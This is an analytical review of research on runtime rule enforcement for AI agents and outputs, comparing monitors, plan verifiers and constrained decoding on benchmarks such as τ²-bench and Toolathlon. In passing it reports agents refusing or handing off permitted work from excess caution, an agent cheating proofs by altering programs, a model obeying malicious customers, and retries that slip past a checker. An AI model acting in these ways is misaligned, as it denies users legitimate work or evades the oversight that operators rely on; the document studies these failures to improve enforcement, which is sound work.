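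Dafny's verifier tries to prove that every call in a plan satisfies the input condition of its tool, that the agent never reaches a step with no way forward, and that every path through the plan obeys the rules. The draft fails the third test, so the planner receives a message naming the broken rule and can add the missing check before the agent calls any tool. To keep plans short, the planner can combine verified sub-plans that Soteria supplies for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds.

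During the conversation, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but doesn't have to follow them. A monitor checks each proposed tool call against the rules and the run's history, and blocks any call that would break a rule. Some rules restrict where a value can come from. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier look-up of the reservation, so the agent can't make it up. After a block, the agent can return to the plan to find a permitted next step.

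He and colleagues tested four models, with one run per task, and reported both raw completion and compliant success. The table shows totals across the four models. AgentSpec used the same rules, translated into its own format.

| Tasks (number of runs) | No enforcement: completed | Of these, within the rules | AgentSpec: completed | Of these, within the rules | Soteria: completed, all within the rules |
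|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (200) | 111 | 72 | 114 | 84 | 140 |
| Retail (456) | 179 | 151 | 162 | 136 | 259 |
| Toolathlon (172) | 31 | 9 | 26 | 5 | 24 |

With Soteria, the agents completed more of the airline and retail tasks than they did without enforcement, even when completions that broke the rules are counted. On Toolathlon, the benchmark of long computer tasks, completions within the rules rose from 9 to 24, while total completions fell from 31 to 24.

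The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show both effects most clearly. Soteria raised its raw completion on the retail tasks from 61 tasks (53.5%) to 103 (90.4%). On 43 Toolathlon tasks, Soteria lowered the number completed from 13 to 8 but raised the number completed within the rules from 5 to 8.

Many of the violations had no effect on the outcome. In one airline conversation, GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without first checking for flown segments, and the benchmark still gave it full credit. In cases like this, the monitor only needs to make the agent do one extra check. The Toolathlon rules require more work, such as reading a file or listing its folder before writing, and reading the file back afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash made 281 write calls without enforcement and 62 with Soteria. With Soteria, it completed one more task than without enforcement, but Claude Haiku 4.5 completed three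 fewer.

AgentSpec's results suggest that blocking alone wouldn't have produced the increases in raw completion. AgentSpec lowered raw completion in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It also lowered compliant success in 9 of the 12, including all four on the retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues had found the opposite with the Qwen models, but those models broke retail rules in most runs, so blocking had many more runs to improve. The models that He and colleagues tested broke them in only 10% to 14% of runs.

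Most of Soteria's largest gain must have come from something other than blocking. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12.3% of the retail tasks, so blocking alone could have raised its compliant success by at most about 12 points. Soteria raised it by 43.9 points, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Unless chance differences between the runs were very large, at least 31 of those points came from runs in which there was nothing to block.

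He and colleagues examined the failures and found that the likely cause was the unguarded agent's excessive caution. It made the required kind of change in only 57% of the retail tasks that called for changing the records. In 23 tasks, it transferred the customer to a human instead. One customer wanted to exchange an item from a delivered order. The agent identified the customer, found the order and looked up the products over 11 calls, then gave up and transferred the customer. With Soteria, the same model completed the exchange in 11 calls, because the plan specified which change to make and with what details.

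The experimental setup may have left more room for improvement than usual. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort and used the same model to play the customer. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks in this setup. In *PolicyGuide*'s experiments, GPT 5.4 completed 80.0% of τ²-bench's retail tasks with no guard and with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. A plan might add much less to an agent that already completes four fifths of its tasks.

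Single runs can also exaggerate the differences between systems. He and colleagues repeated the airline experiment five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria three planning retries instead of eight. Average compliant success was 35.2% without enforcement, 48.0% with AgentSpec and 50.8% with Soteria, which scored 60.0% in the main experiment. Blocking may therefore explain most of the gain in compliant success for this model, whereas it can explain only a small part of the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks.

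### Requests to carry out and requests to refuse

A single completion rate can combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. In 24 of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for a change that the policy forbids, and the agent succeeds by refusing. In the other 26, the agent must make a permitted change correctly. A checker can easily raise completion on the first group and lower it on the second.

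Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe a system that turns a policy document into program code that runs before tool calls. This system, ToolGuard, is one of three checkers compared in *PolicyGuide*. The other two rely on a language model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examines each proposed change against a checklist and the conversation so far, while *PolicyGuide* also guides the agent through the procedure. These are the average success rates of a GPT 5.4 agent over four runs per task:

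| Checker | Requests to refuse | Requests to carry out | All airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| *PolicyGuard* | 100.0% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| *PolicyGuide* | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

ToolGuard improved refusals by about ten points but halved success on permitted changes, so the agent completed fewer tasks overall. This is strong evidence that a checker written in code can reduce how much legitimate work an agent completes.

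The agent made the permitted change in all four runs on 5 of the 26 tasks, both with and without ToolGuard. On the other 21 tasks, it succeeded in 25 runs without ToolGuard but only 2 with it. With ToolGuard, the agent completed a task either almost every time or almost never. ToolGuard may have wrongly blocked calls that some tasks required, which would stop the agent on every attempt.

Blocking doesn't have to cause such a loss. *PolicyGuard* also blocks calls, and success on permitted changes stayed about the same, while *PolicyGuide* raised it by 15 points. But a language model can misjudge a call, so neither system guarantees that the agent follows the policy. *PolicyGuide* also intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each message from the customer, so an agent that immediately tries again can get through.

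The checks that Reddy and colleagues tested run as ordinary code, yet they raised raw task completion. Most of the increase came from the 26 airline tasks where a check blocked at least one call. On those tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

The same approach added little on the retail tasks. The shop's tools already block many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending, and return an error that the agent can respond to. But the airline's cancellation tool accepts any existing reservation. Such checks therefore raise raw completion mainly when the tools would otherwise make a forbidden change and the benchmark counts that change as a failure.

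### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Agent-C's gains were much smaller for the stronger models. Two things could explain this: the stronger models break fewer rules, or they benefit less each time the checker stops them. Dividing the gain in compliant success by the share of unconstrained runs with a violation separates the two:

$$q = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{V}$$

If enforcement changes nothing in the other runs, $q$ is the share of rule-breaking runs that it turns into compliant successes.

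On the retail tasks, $q$ was between 40% and 51% for the Qwen models, 32% for GPT-5 and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stronger models benefited about as much from each prevented violation, but their total gain was small because they broke rules in fewer than one run in ten. Part of the difference in total gain could come from the method, since Agent-C could intervene within a call for the Qwen models but had to resample whole calls for the other two. But when Kamath and colleagues resampled whole calls for Qwen3-8B, its rate of compliant success still rose from 11.3% without enforcement to 36.5%.

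The results were different on the airline tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still broke rules in nearly 30% of runs, but $q$ was only 17% and 5%, compared with 29% to 42% for the Qwen models. When a violation was prevented, GPT-5 and Claude seldom went on to complete the task within the rules. They may have broken rules mostly on tasks they would have failed anyway, or they may have completed tasks by breaking rules and found no permitted way to complete them once violations were prevented.

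Reddy and colleagues also applied the same checks to GPT-5.2. The checks blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs, about half as many as with GPT-4o mini, but raw completion still rose by 10.4 points, from 61.2% to 71.6%, compared with 12.4 points for GPT-4o mini. The GPT-5.2 experiment had no replication, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

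With Soteria, the strongest model gained the most on two of the three benchmarks and lost the most on the third. These are the raw completion rates that He and colleagues reported without enforcement and with Soteria:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% → 60.0% | 27.2% → 35.1% | 11.6% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 62.0% | 37.7% → 45.6% | 14.0% → 16.3% |
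| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% → 70.0% | 38.6% → 56.1% | 16.3% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% → 88.0% | 53.5% → 90.4% | 30.2% → 18.6% |

The pattern on the airline and retail tasks makes sense if most of the benefit came from the plan. The same model writes the plan and carries it out, so a stronger model can gain more from planning. A plan can also help when the agent would have broken no rules, so a low violation rate doesn't limit the gain. Blocking should help less as models learn to follow policies, but a plan may keep helping until models can organize the task equally well without one.

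Stronger models still need enforcement for safety, though. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail conversations in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93.0% of the ordinary retail runs but in only 4 of these 17 conversations, and in 5 it did what the malicious customer wanted. With Agent-C, it broke no rules in any of the 17.

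## Does the gain come from forbidding or from informing?

Researchers can separate the effect of blocking an output from the effect of explaining the violation by keeping the rule the same and varying only what follows a violation. Several papers report such comparisons among their ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They show that when a model breaks many rules, blocking with little explanation can greatly increase how often it completes tasks without breaking them. There is much weaker evidence that blocking alone helps agents complete more tasks overall.

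### Rejecting with and without an explanation

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct test on HumanEvalDafny by turning off SEVerA's violation feedback, which identifies the part of the rule an answer broke. The planner knew the rule whether this feedback was on or off.

| Version | Honest proofs (of 99) | Success rate | Final output came from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84 | 84.8% | – |
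| Constraint, no violation feedback | about 88 | 88.8% | 9.1% |
| Constraint and violation feedback | 96 | 97.0% | 5.1% |

Of the 12.2-point gain, 4.0 points came with the constraint and 8.2 with the message. The four proofs gained with the constraint could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.5), and the eight gained with the message are borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). The first four also may not be due to blocking, because the constrained agent is a different program, which the planner designed around the rule.

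The unconstrained agent also verified 88 programs, counting the four it altered. Without the message, then, the constraint eliminated successful cheating and left the number of verified programs about the same. We would expect this if blocking only replaced each successful cheat with a legitimate proof, although the two agents may have verified different programs.

The message about forbidden edits produced eight more proofs, partly because fewer programs ended in the fallback, about five instead of nine. The message may also help earlier in the run. A round that ends in the fallback achieves nothing, so an agent that stops making forbidden edits has more of its five rounds left to work on the proof. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on one benchmark with one model, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

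Agent-C comes closer to forbidding without informing. In its published algorithm, a rejected call produces no message about the rule it broke. The system generates another call, and the model receives a general error message listing possible reasons only after the last retry. Kamath and colleagues compared two ways of retrying with Qwen3-8B. One resends the whole prompt. The other keeps the text before the rejected call and regenerates only from the tool's name onward, or only a single argument if that argument has the wrong type.

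| Method | Retail: compliant success | Airline: compliant success | Output discarded (retail, airline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 11.3% | 12.0% | – |
| Send the whole prompt again | 36.5% | 36.7% | 43%, 55% |
| Regenerate part of the call | 42.1% | 39.3% | 5%, 5% |

Both methods enforced the policy perfectly and more than tripled compliant success. The model always had the written policy in its prompt, so it didn't need an explanation of each violation to do better. But compliant success doesn't show whether the model completed more tasks overall.

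The retries also gave the models some information. Kamath and colleagues ran the Qwen models at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a plain retry would have produced the same forbidden call. They write that Agent-C penalizes repeats of a rejected call, and this penalty or the final error message was probably much of the reason the models changed their calls.

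Regenerating part of the call completed about six more retail tasks and one more airline task than starting again. That difference could be chance, but regenerating part of the call also discarded much less text. This reduction comes from a better way of retrying, since the two methods forbid the same calls.

### What the fallback figures rule out

Banerjee and colleagues base their case for pruning on SEVerA's lead over the best competing system, both including and excluding the cases settled by the fallback.

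| Benchmark | Cases settled by the fallback | Lead, all cases (points) | Lead without fallback cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 5.1% | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | 7.9% | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| τ²-Bench retail | 15.6% | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 21.6% | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Word problems | 2.1% | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The fallback can't be the main cause of the lead, but SEVerA differs from its competitors in many other ways. In customer service, the competitor is Agent-C, which checks tool calls against the same policy and also broke no rules. Because both agents forbid violations, SEVerA's lead over Agent-C can't measure the benefit of forbidding them.

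On the word problems, 12.8 of the 21.3 points came from tuning the model, which happens after the search for a program. Blocking can't fully explain even the untuned agent's improvement over the bare model. The untuned agent solved 25 of the 47 test problems, and the bare model solved 18. The bare model wrote badly formed expressions for only five problems, so even if blocking had turned all five into correct answers, two of the seven extra solutions would need another explanation, such as a better prompt or chance.

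Banerjee and colleagues also offer another explanation for the same figures. In discussing the finished agents, they credit the improvement to "the specialized program structure", meaning the separate components for different kinds of error. A planner could write such a structure without a verifier rejecting any of its drafts. To isolate the effect of pruning, they would have to compare searches with the verifier on and off, giving the planner the same rule and the same guarded calls in both.

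### Checking the plan and checking the action

Soteria's ablation tests something similar for plans by adding one component at a time on the 50 airline tasks. Each cell gives the number of tasks completed, then the number completed within the rules.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, no enforcement | 24, 17 | 26, 14 |
| Unverified plan | 27, 22 | 29, 16 |
| Verified plan | 28, 23 | 28, 16 |
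| Verified plan with ready-made sub-plans | 27, 25 | 31, 19 |
| The same, with a monitor that blocks calls | 30, 30 | 31, 31 |

Verifying the plan added one compliant success for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash. This small effect suggests that rejecting bad candidates isn't enough to steer an agent toward good behavior, but it may also be small because the agent can depart from its plan and many plans never passed verification. Without sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in only 38 of 60 planning turns, even with eight retries.

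These failures also show a limit of feedback. The planner received a specific message each time, but plans that broke a policy rule often kept breaking it because they needed a new design rather than a small correction. Sub-plans for standard procedures raised the number of verified plans to 65 of 68. The remaining errors were mostly syntax errors, which the planner could fix by retrying.

The monitor had a much larger effect. For Gemini 3 Flash, the entire gain was in compliance. For GPT-5.4-mini, the monitor added five compliant successes and three completions, but each version ran only once per task, so a difference of three could be chance. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor without the plan or without giving the agent a reason for each block, so the ablation measures blocking and guidance together.

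### Warnings and terminated runs

AgentLTL compares the widest range of responses to a violation. In one of its workflows, the agent calls a tool that returns a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, then adds up the results with a fourth. The prompt describes the whole procedure. A program follows this procedure to find the correct answer and sequence of calls, then derives the rules from that sequence. The rules cover which branch to take, which arguments to use, and the order and number of calls.

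Elkoussy and Perez ran each of the seven models 360 times in each of three settings: no enforcement, the block-and-warn gate, and a gate that ends the run after three violations of the same rule. In the table, compliance is the weighted share of rules the agent followed, and accuracy is the share of correct final answers.

| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Warning | Run ended | Accuracy: no enforcement | Warning | Run ended |
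|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
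| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

The two models whose compliance fell slightly under warnings, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had started with the highest scores. Ending the run produced the lowest accuracy in five models and the lowest compliance in three, not four as Elkoussy and Perez write.

Warnings raised accuracy by about two points on average, but the effect varied widely by model. Gemma-4-31B gained 40 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 23, while the other five models all lost accuracy. When the system instead ended the run after three violations, Gemma-4-31B did no better than with no enforcement, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse. Both settings blocked the same calls and told the agent about the violation, so forbidding and informing improved these two models' accuracy only when they could keep trying.

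A rule can lower accuracy even when it describes a correct procedure, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With no enforcement, this model answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed the check on the overall order of calls only 15.3% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez observed that models often send calls in parallel that the procedure lists one after another, and such shortcuts evidently worked for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With warnings, it passed the order check 66.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. The prompt had already described the procedure, so the warnings could add little information about the task.

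Block-and-warn can't show what a warning alone would achieve, because the gate always stops the call the first time. Agents repeated the call to override the gate in only about 2% of cases. Elkoussy and Perez count any other next step as listening to the warning, including a call with different arguments that may break the same rule again, so the low override rate doesn't show that agents usually corrected their mistakes.

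### When models fail to use the message

A precise message helps only if the model can act on it. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 tool-use tasks that averaged seven kinds of rule each. Some rules limit the number of tool calls or fix their order, while others set the length or format of the final answer. The prompt states the rules, and a checker examines every step. If the agent calls a tool too early, for example, the checker rejects the call and names the tools that must come first.

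Even so, all nine models broke a rule in more than half of the runs, and most of them corrected fewer than 60% of their violations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correction rate, at 65.4%, and OpenAI's o3 the lowest, at 18.6%. Some violations can't be corrected, however specific the message, because the agent can't undo what it did, as when it has used up its allowed tool calls.

Ye and colleagues report two success rates. One counts only tasks solved without any violation, and the other also counts tasks in which the model corrected every violation after feedback. With extended reasoning turned on, the results for the two best models were:

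| Model | Solved with no violation | Also counting corrected violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 34.2% |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules, but Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from its violations more often and solved more tasks. More than half of Claude's successes came after a correction, compared with about a quarter of GPT-5.2's. Adding such a checker would therefore improve compliant success much more with Claude than with GPT-5.2. The experiment didn't test blocking violations without explaining them, so it doesn't show how many of these corrections depended on the explanation.

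Extended reasoning raised correction rates after feedback for four models, including both in the table, but not for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 sometimes changed correct arguments while trying to fix a wrong one, so the call failed again. This may be less of a problem in SEVerA's Dafny task, where the message concerns a single rule, which the model can satisfy by restoring the original code.

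### Rules as a training signal

A rule can also inform a model through the training reward, without blocking anything. When SEVerA tuned agents on the word problems, its guard blocked every badly formed expression whatever the reward, so forbidding can't explain the differences between the tuned agents. Training on the rule alone added only one correct answer, probably because a well-formed expression can still be the wrong answer. Banerjee and colleagues call the rule and the task reward complementary, since training on both raised accuracy by 12.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the rule alone and 8.5 for the task reward alone. But with 47 test problems, the combined gain is only one correct answer more than the sum of the separate gains, and even the full improvement, from 25 correct answers to 31, could be chance (*p* = 0.3).

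AgentLTL's training produced a much larger gain. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward was for complying with the rules, a quarter for the correct answer, and a quarter for similarity to the correct sequence of tool calls. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 56.2% to 77.5%. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the trained model worked through the procedure instead of repeating calls without making progress.

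The model also improved on tasks unlike those it had trained on. On two types of workflow that the researchers had left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. On familiar workflows with new tool names, it rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. Memorizing particular sequences therefore can't explain the gain. But on seven tasks with nested loops, correct answers fell from six to one.

The content of the rules may explain why training on them seems to have helped much more here than in SEVerA. AgentLTL's rules spell out nearly the whole solution, while a rule about well-formed expressions doesn't show how to solve a word problem. A model that follows half of AgentLTL's rules gets partial credit for its progress, even if its final answer is wrong. But Elkoussy and Perez didn't train a version on correct answers alone, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the rules. The trained model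 still broke rules carrying more than a fifth of the total weight, so a developer who needed every rule followed would still have to enforce them.

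## Constraining each token versus checking the finished output

When a rule concerns the form of an output, such as a formula that must parse or a program that must compile, a developer can enforce it at every token or check the finished output. Either method can produce more correct answers if the model often makes formal errors. But enforcing the rule at every token can also produce fewer correct answers, mainly when the rule leaves the model no room to reason first or when the checker rejects valid outputs along with invalid ones. Strong models make few formal errors, so they have little to gain from either method, though most of the recent ones also lose little.

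### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds a check each time the model writes a token:

1. The model gives a probability to every token it could write next.
2. The checker finds the tokens after which the text could still become a valid output.
3. The system sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
4. The system draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text. The model can stop only when the text is a complete, valid output.

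If $s$ is the text so far and $A(s)$ is the set of permitted next tokens, the new probability of a permitted token $t$ is

$$P_{\text{blocked}}(t \mid s) = \frac{P(t \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} P(u \mid s)}$$

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript, a language whose compiler checks that each value has the right type. CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. Without constraints, the model continued with `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With constraints, the checker blocked that continuation but permitted `.toString()`, which turns the number into text, and the model completed the program correctly.

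The checker rarely rejects a token. In one test with a small model, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time. But a program can contain hundreds of tokens, so even rare rejections can affect many programs.

### How blocking tokens distorts the output

Suppose a model starts 90% of its outputs with "a" and the other 10% with "b". Without constraints, only 1% of the outputs that start with "a" are valid, but all of those that start with "b" are.

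| First token | Model alone | Share completed validly | Blocking tokens | Keeping valid whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90% | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| b | 10% | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 start with "a" and 9 of those are valid, while all 100 that start with "b" are valid. A system that draws whole outputs and keeps the valid ones therefore keeps 109, of which 8% start with "a". Token blocking can't match that share, because either first token could still lead to a valid output, so the checker blocks neither. The model still starts with "a" 90% of the time, and the checker then forces it into continuations it would rarely have produced.

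Park, Wang and colleagues analyzed this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). To correct it, a system would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. In the example, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "a" and 0.1 × 1 for "b", which again makes "a" 8% of the total. Computing that chance exactly would require checking every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues estimate it by drawing outputs, recording the invalid ones and excluding them from later draws. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this becomes slow when there are many different errors, since the method has to encounter each one before excluding it.

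The size of the distortion depends on how much probability the checker removes. A formula in *AdapTrack* (2025) implies that blocking divides the probability of each valid output by the share of probability permitted at each step. In the example, the valid "a" outputs had a total probability of 0.9%, and dividing by the permitted share of 0.01 raises it to 90%. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion adds up over the steps, so a long output in an unfamiliar format can be very different from anything the model would normally write.

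Checking whole outputs preserves the model's relative probabilities among the valid ones, but it takes more samples. In the example, only 10.9% of outputs are valid, so the system needs about nine samples on average. A guarded call that stops after five samples would return its fallback 56% of the time.

Distortion lowers quality only if the forced outputs are worse than the others, and correcting it doesn't always help. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared ordinary constrained decoding with methods that draw ten outputs and reweight them. On one task, ordinary decoding scored 0.339. None of the reweighting methods did meaningfully better, and one scored only 0.236. Training the model with the grammar switched on raised the score above 0.55 with a single output per input. Apparently the model needed to learn to write well under the grammar, which reweighting its existing outputs couldn't achieve.

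### Room to reason before the answer

A rule that permits only the final answer also prevents the model from writing out intermediate steps. Suppose it must decide whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. If it can write freely, it can list the points it has reached and follow the links one by one. With only "yes" or "no" permitted, it must find the answer in a single pass through its layers, and the number of layers is fixed however many points there are.

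*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves this. When the rule allows only a finite set of answers and no reasoning, a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. The route problem is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NL, and the two are widely believed to differ. The limit disappears if the rule lets the model reason before answering, because for any procedure with a reasonable number of steps, some model can write out the steps and give the result.

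The proof doesn't cover tasks with infinitely many possible answers, such as writing a formula, and it concerns the best possible model rather than any actual one. But it explains why a harmless-looking rule about the answer can make a problem unsolvable.

CRANE, the method that Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues propose, constrains only the formulas, which the model is prompted to put between `<<` and `>>`. The checker blocks invalid tokens between these markers, and the model writes freely everywhere else.

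One test problem asks for the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free and the first paid hour has its own price. A model that could write only the formula produced a valid but wrong one. A model that reasoned without constraints wrote a formula containing a function the grammar doesn't allow. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct.

The full experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are formulas, and nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies, calculated from the published results:

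| | No tokens blocked | Tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Reasoning first | 31.6% | 36.7% |

Blocking tokens raised the average in both rows. When the models gave only an answer, the effect ranged from −1 to +5 points. When they reasoned first, all nine gained 2 to 10 points. Constrained answers without reasoning (28.3%) scored about three points below unconstrained answers with reasoning (31.6%), but that gap comes from leaving out the reasoning, not from the constraints.

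Repairing malformed formulas probably doesn't explain the whole gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved by ten points, but the share of its formulas that parsed rose by only five. CRANE also limited formulas to the variables in the problem and checked the ones the models wrote while reasoning, and either could have helped a model reach the correct answer. This result is some of the better evidence that blocking tokens can steer a model toward a correct answer.

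On a second task, translating sentences into formal logic, the grammar allowed the models to reason in comments. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 32.0% without constraints, 39.4% with the grammar enforced from the first token and 46.3% with CRANE. Only 57% of its unconstrained translations compiled, so many needed repair.

### Do format requirements make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Tam and colleagues, started most of this debate. It compared models' free-text answers with their answers in required formats such as JSON, a standard data format for software. Strict formats tended to hurt reasoning but could improve classification, where a format limits the possible answers. Most models did about as well as with free text when they answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format.

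Later work questioned whether the format was the cause. Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Asking for a format can also lengthen the prompt, shorten the reasoning and change how researchers extract the answer, so researchers who make a simple comparison can mistake the effect of any of these changes for an effect of the format.

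Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the request for a format from the blocking of tokens. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats:

| | Accuracy | Outputs in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the accuracy loss appeared when the models were asked for a format, before the system had blocked any tokens. The models tended to write less when asked for a format, and their answers changed from right to wrong most often when the length changed most. Letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer in a second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. So did letting it think before writing the formatted answer, though this lowered accuracy in more cases than reformatting did.

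Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so they also gave credit for correct answers in a broken format. A program that needs valid JSON would fail on those answers. If format errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, enforcing the format would have raised the share of answers that were both correct and usable from about 32% to 51%. By that measure, the experiment shows a large benefit. Compliant success and raw completion can similarly move in opposite directions in tool use.

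When the format leaves no room for reasoning, even that benefit can disappear. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) made small models produce only an answer in a fixed format. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct hardly changed, going from about 12% to 11%. Enforcement mostly turned malformed outputs into well-formed wrong ones, which are harder for other software to detect.

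The length of the required format also matters. Fan asked models to solve hard competition problems and fill in a long JSON form with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. When the prompt requested the same content in prose, accuracy was 80.7%. Most of the loss with JSON came from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off about half of the answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, JSON accuracy was 84.0%.

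GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% on the same problems without reaching the length limit, so length alone can't explain every loss. When it had to submit its answer through a function call and wrote no reasoning first, it solved 10%. Fan didn't test systems that enforce a detailed format token by token, so these losses come mainly from what the models had to write rather than from blocked tokens.

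A format can also improve reasoning if it asks for a useful intermediate step. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), the model fills in a form describing which variables may cause which, then uses it to answer. Detailed instructions or an extra turn of prose couldn't account for the improvement. The share of logic puzzles gpt-5.4-nano solved also rose by 7 to 14 percentage points when Lee and colleagues asked for a structured answer without enforcing the structure. These gains come from telling the model how to organize its work and don't require blocking any tokens.

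### One type checker, two opposite results

Constraints are more likely to help with code, because a program that doesn't compile is useless. Mündler and colleagues tested type checking on six open-weight models and reduced compilation errors by more than half. In relative terms, the number of correct programs rose by an average of 3.5% when the models wrote programs from a description, 5.0% when they translated them from Python and 37.0% when they repaired programs that hadn't compiled.

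Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker on the same six models and found the opposite. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved in each experiment, without the checker and then with it. The second column uses Biagiola and colleagues' least random sampling setting.

| Model | Mündler and colleagues | Biagiola and colleagues |
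|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% → 30.2% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% → 58.3% | 58.4% → 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% → 71.2% | 70.4% → 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% → 71.1% | 74.8% → 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% → 43.4% | 50.3% → 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% → 81.8% | 82.3% → 72.3% |

The main difference is when Mündler and colleagues used the checker. It covers only part of TypeScript, so they first let the model write freely and kept every program that compiled. They used the checker only to generate replacements for programs that didn't compile. A program that doesn't compile is always wrong, so replacing it can't lower the score. The replacement was also a second attempt, which the unconstrained models didn't get. Gemma 2 27B wrote 26 programs that compiled only on this second attempt, and 17 of them were correct, but an unconstrained retry might have fixed some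 of those too.

Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every program from the first token. The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints. For example, it rejects programs that use a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows.

In one task, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, a helper function it would normally have defined further down. After it wrote `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The finished program compiled but was wrong. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens. Such unfinished programs are one reason fewer of Qwen2.5 32B's programs compiled with the checker (90.9%) than without it (98.1%).

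A check on the finished program would also have rejected the version with `isPalindrome`, but the model could then have started again and defined the helper first. Token blocking instead left it with half a name to complete.

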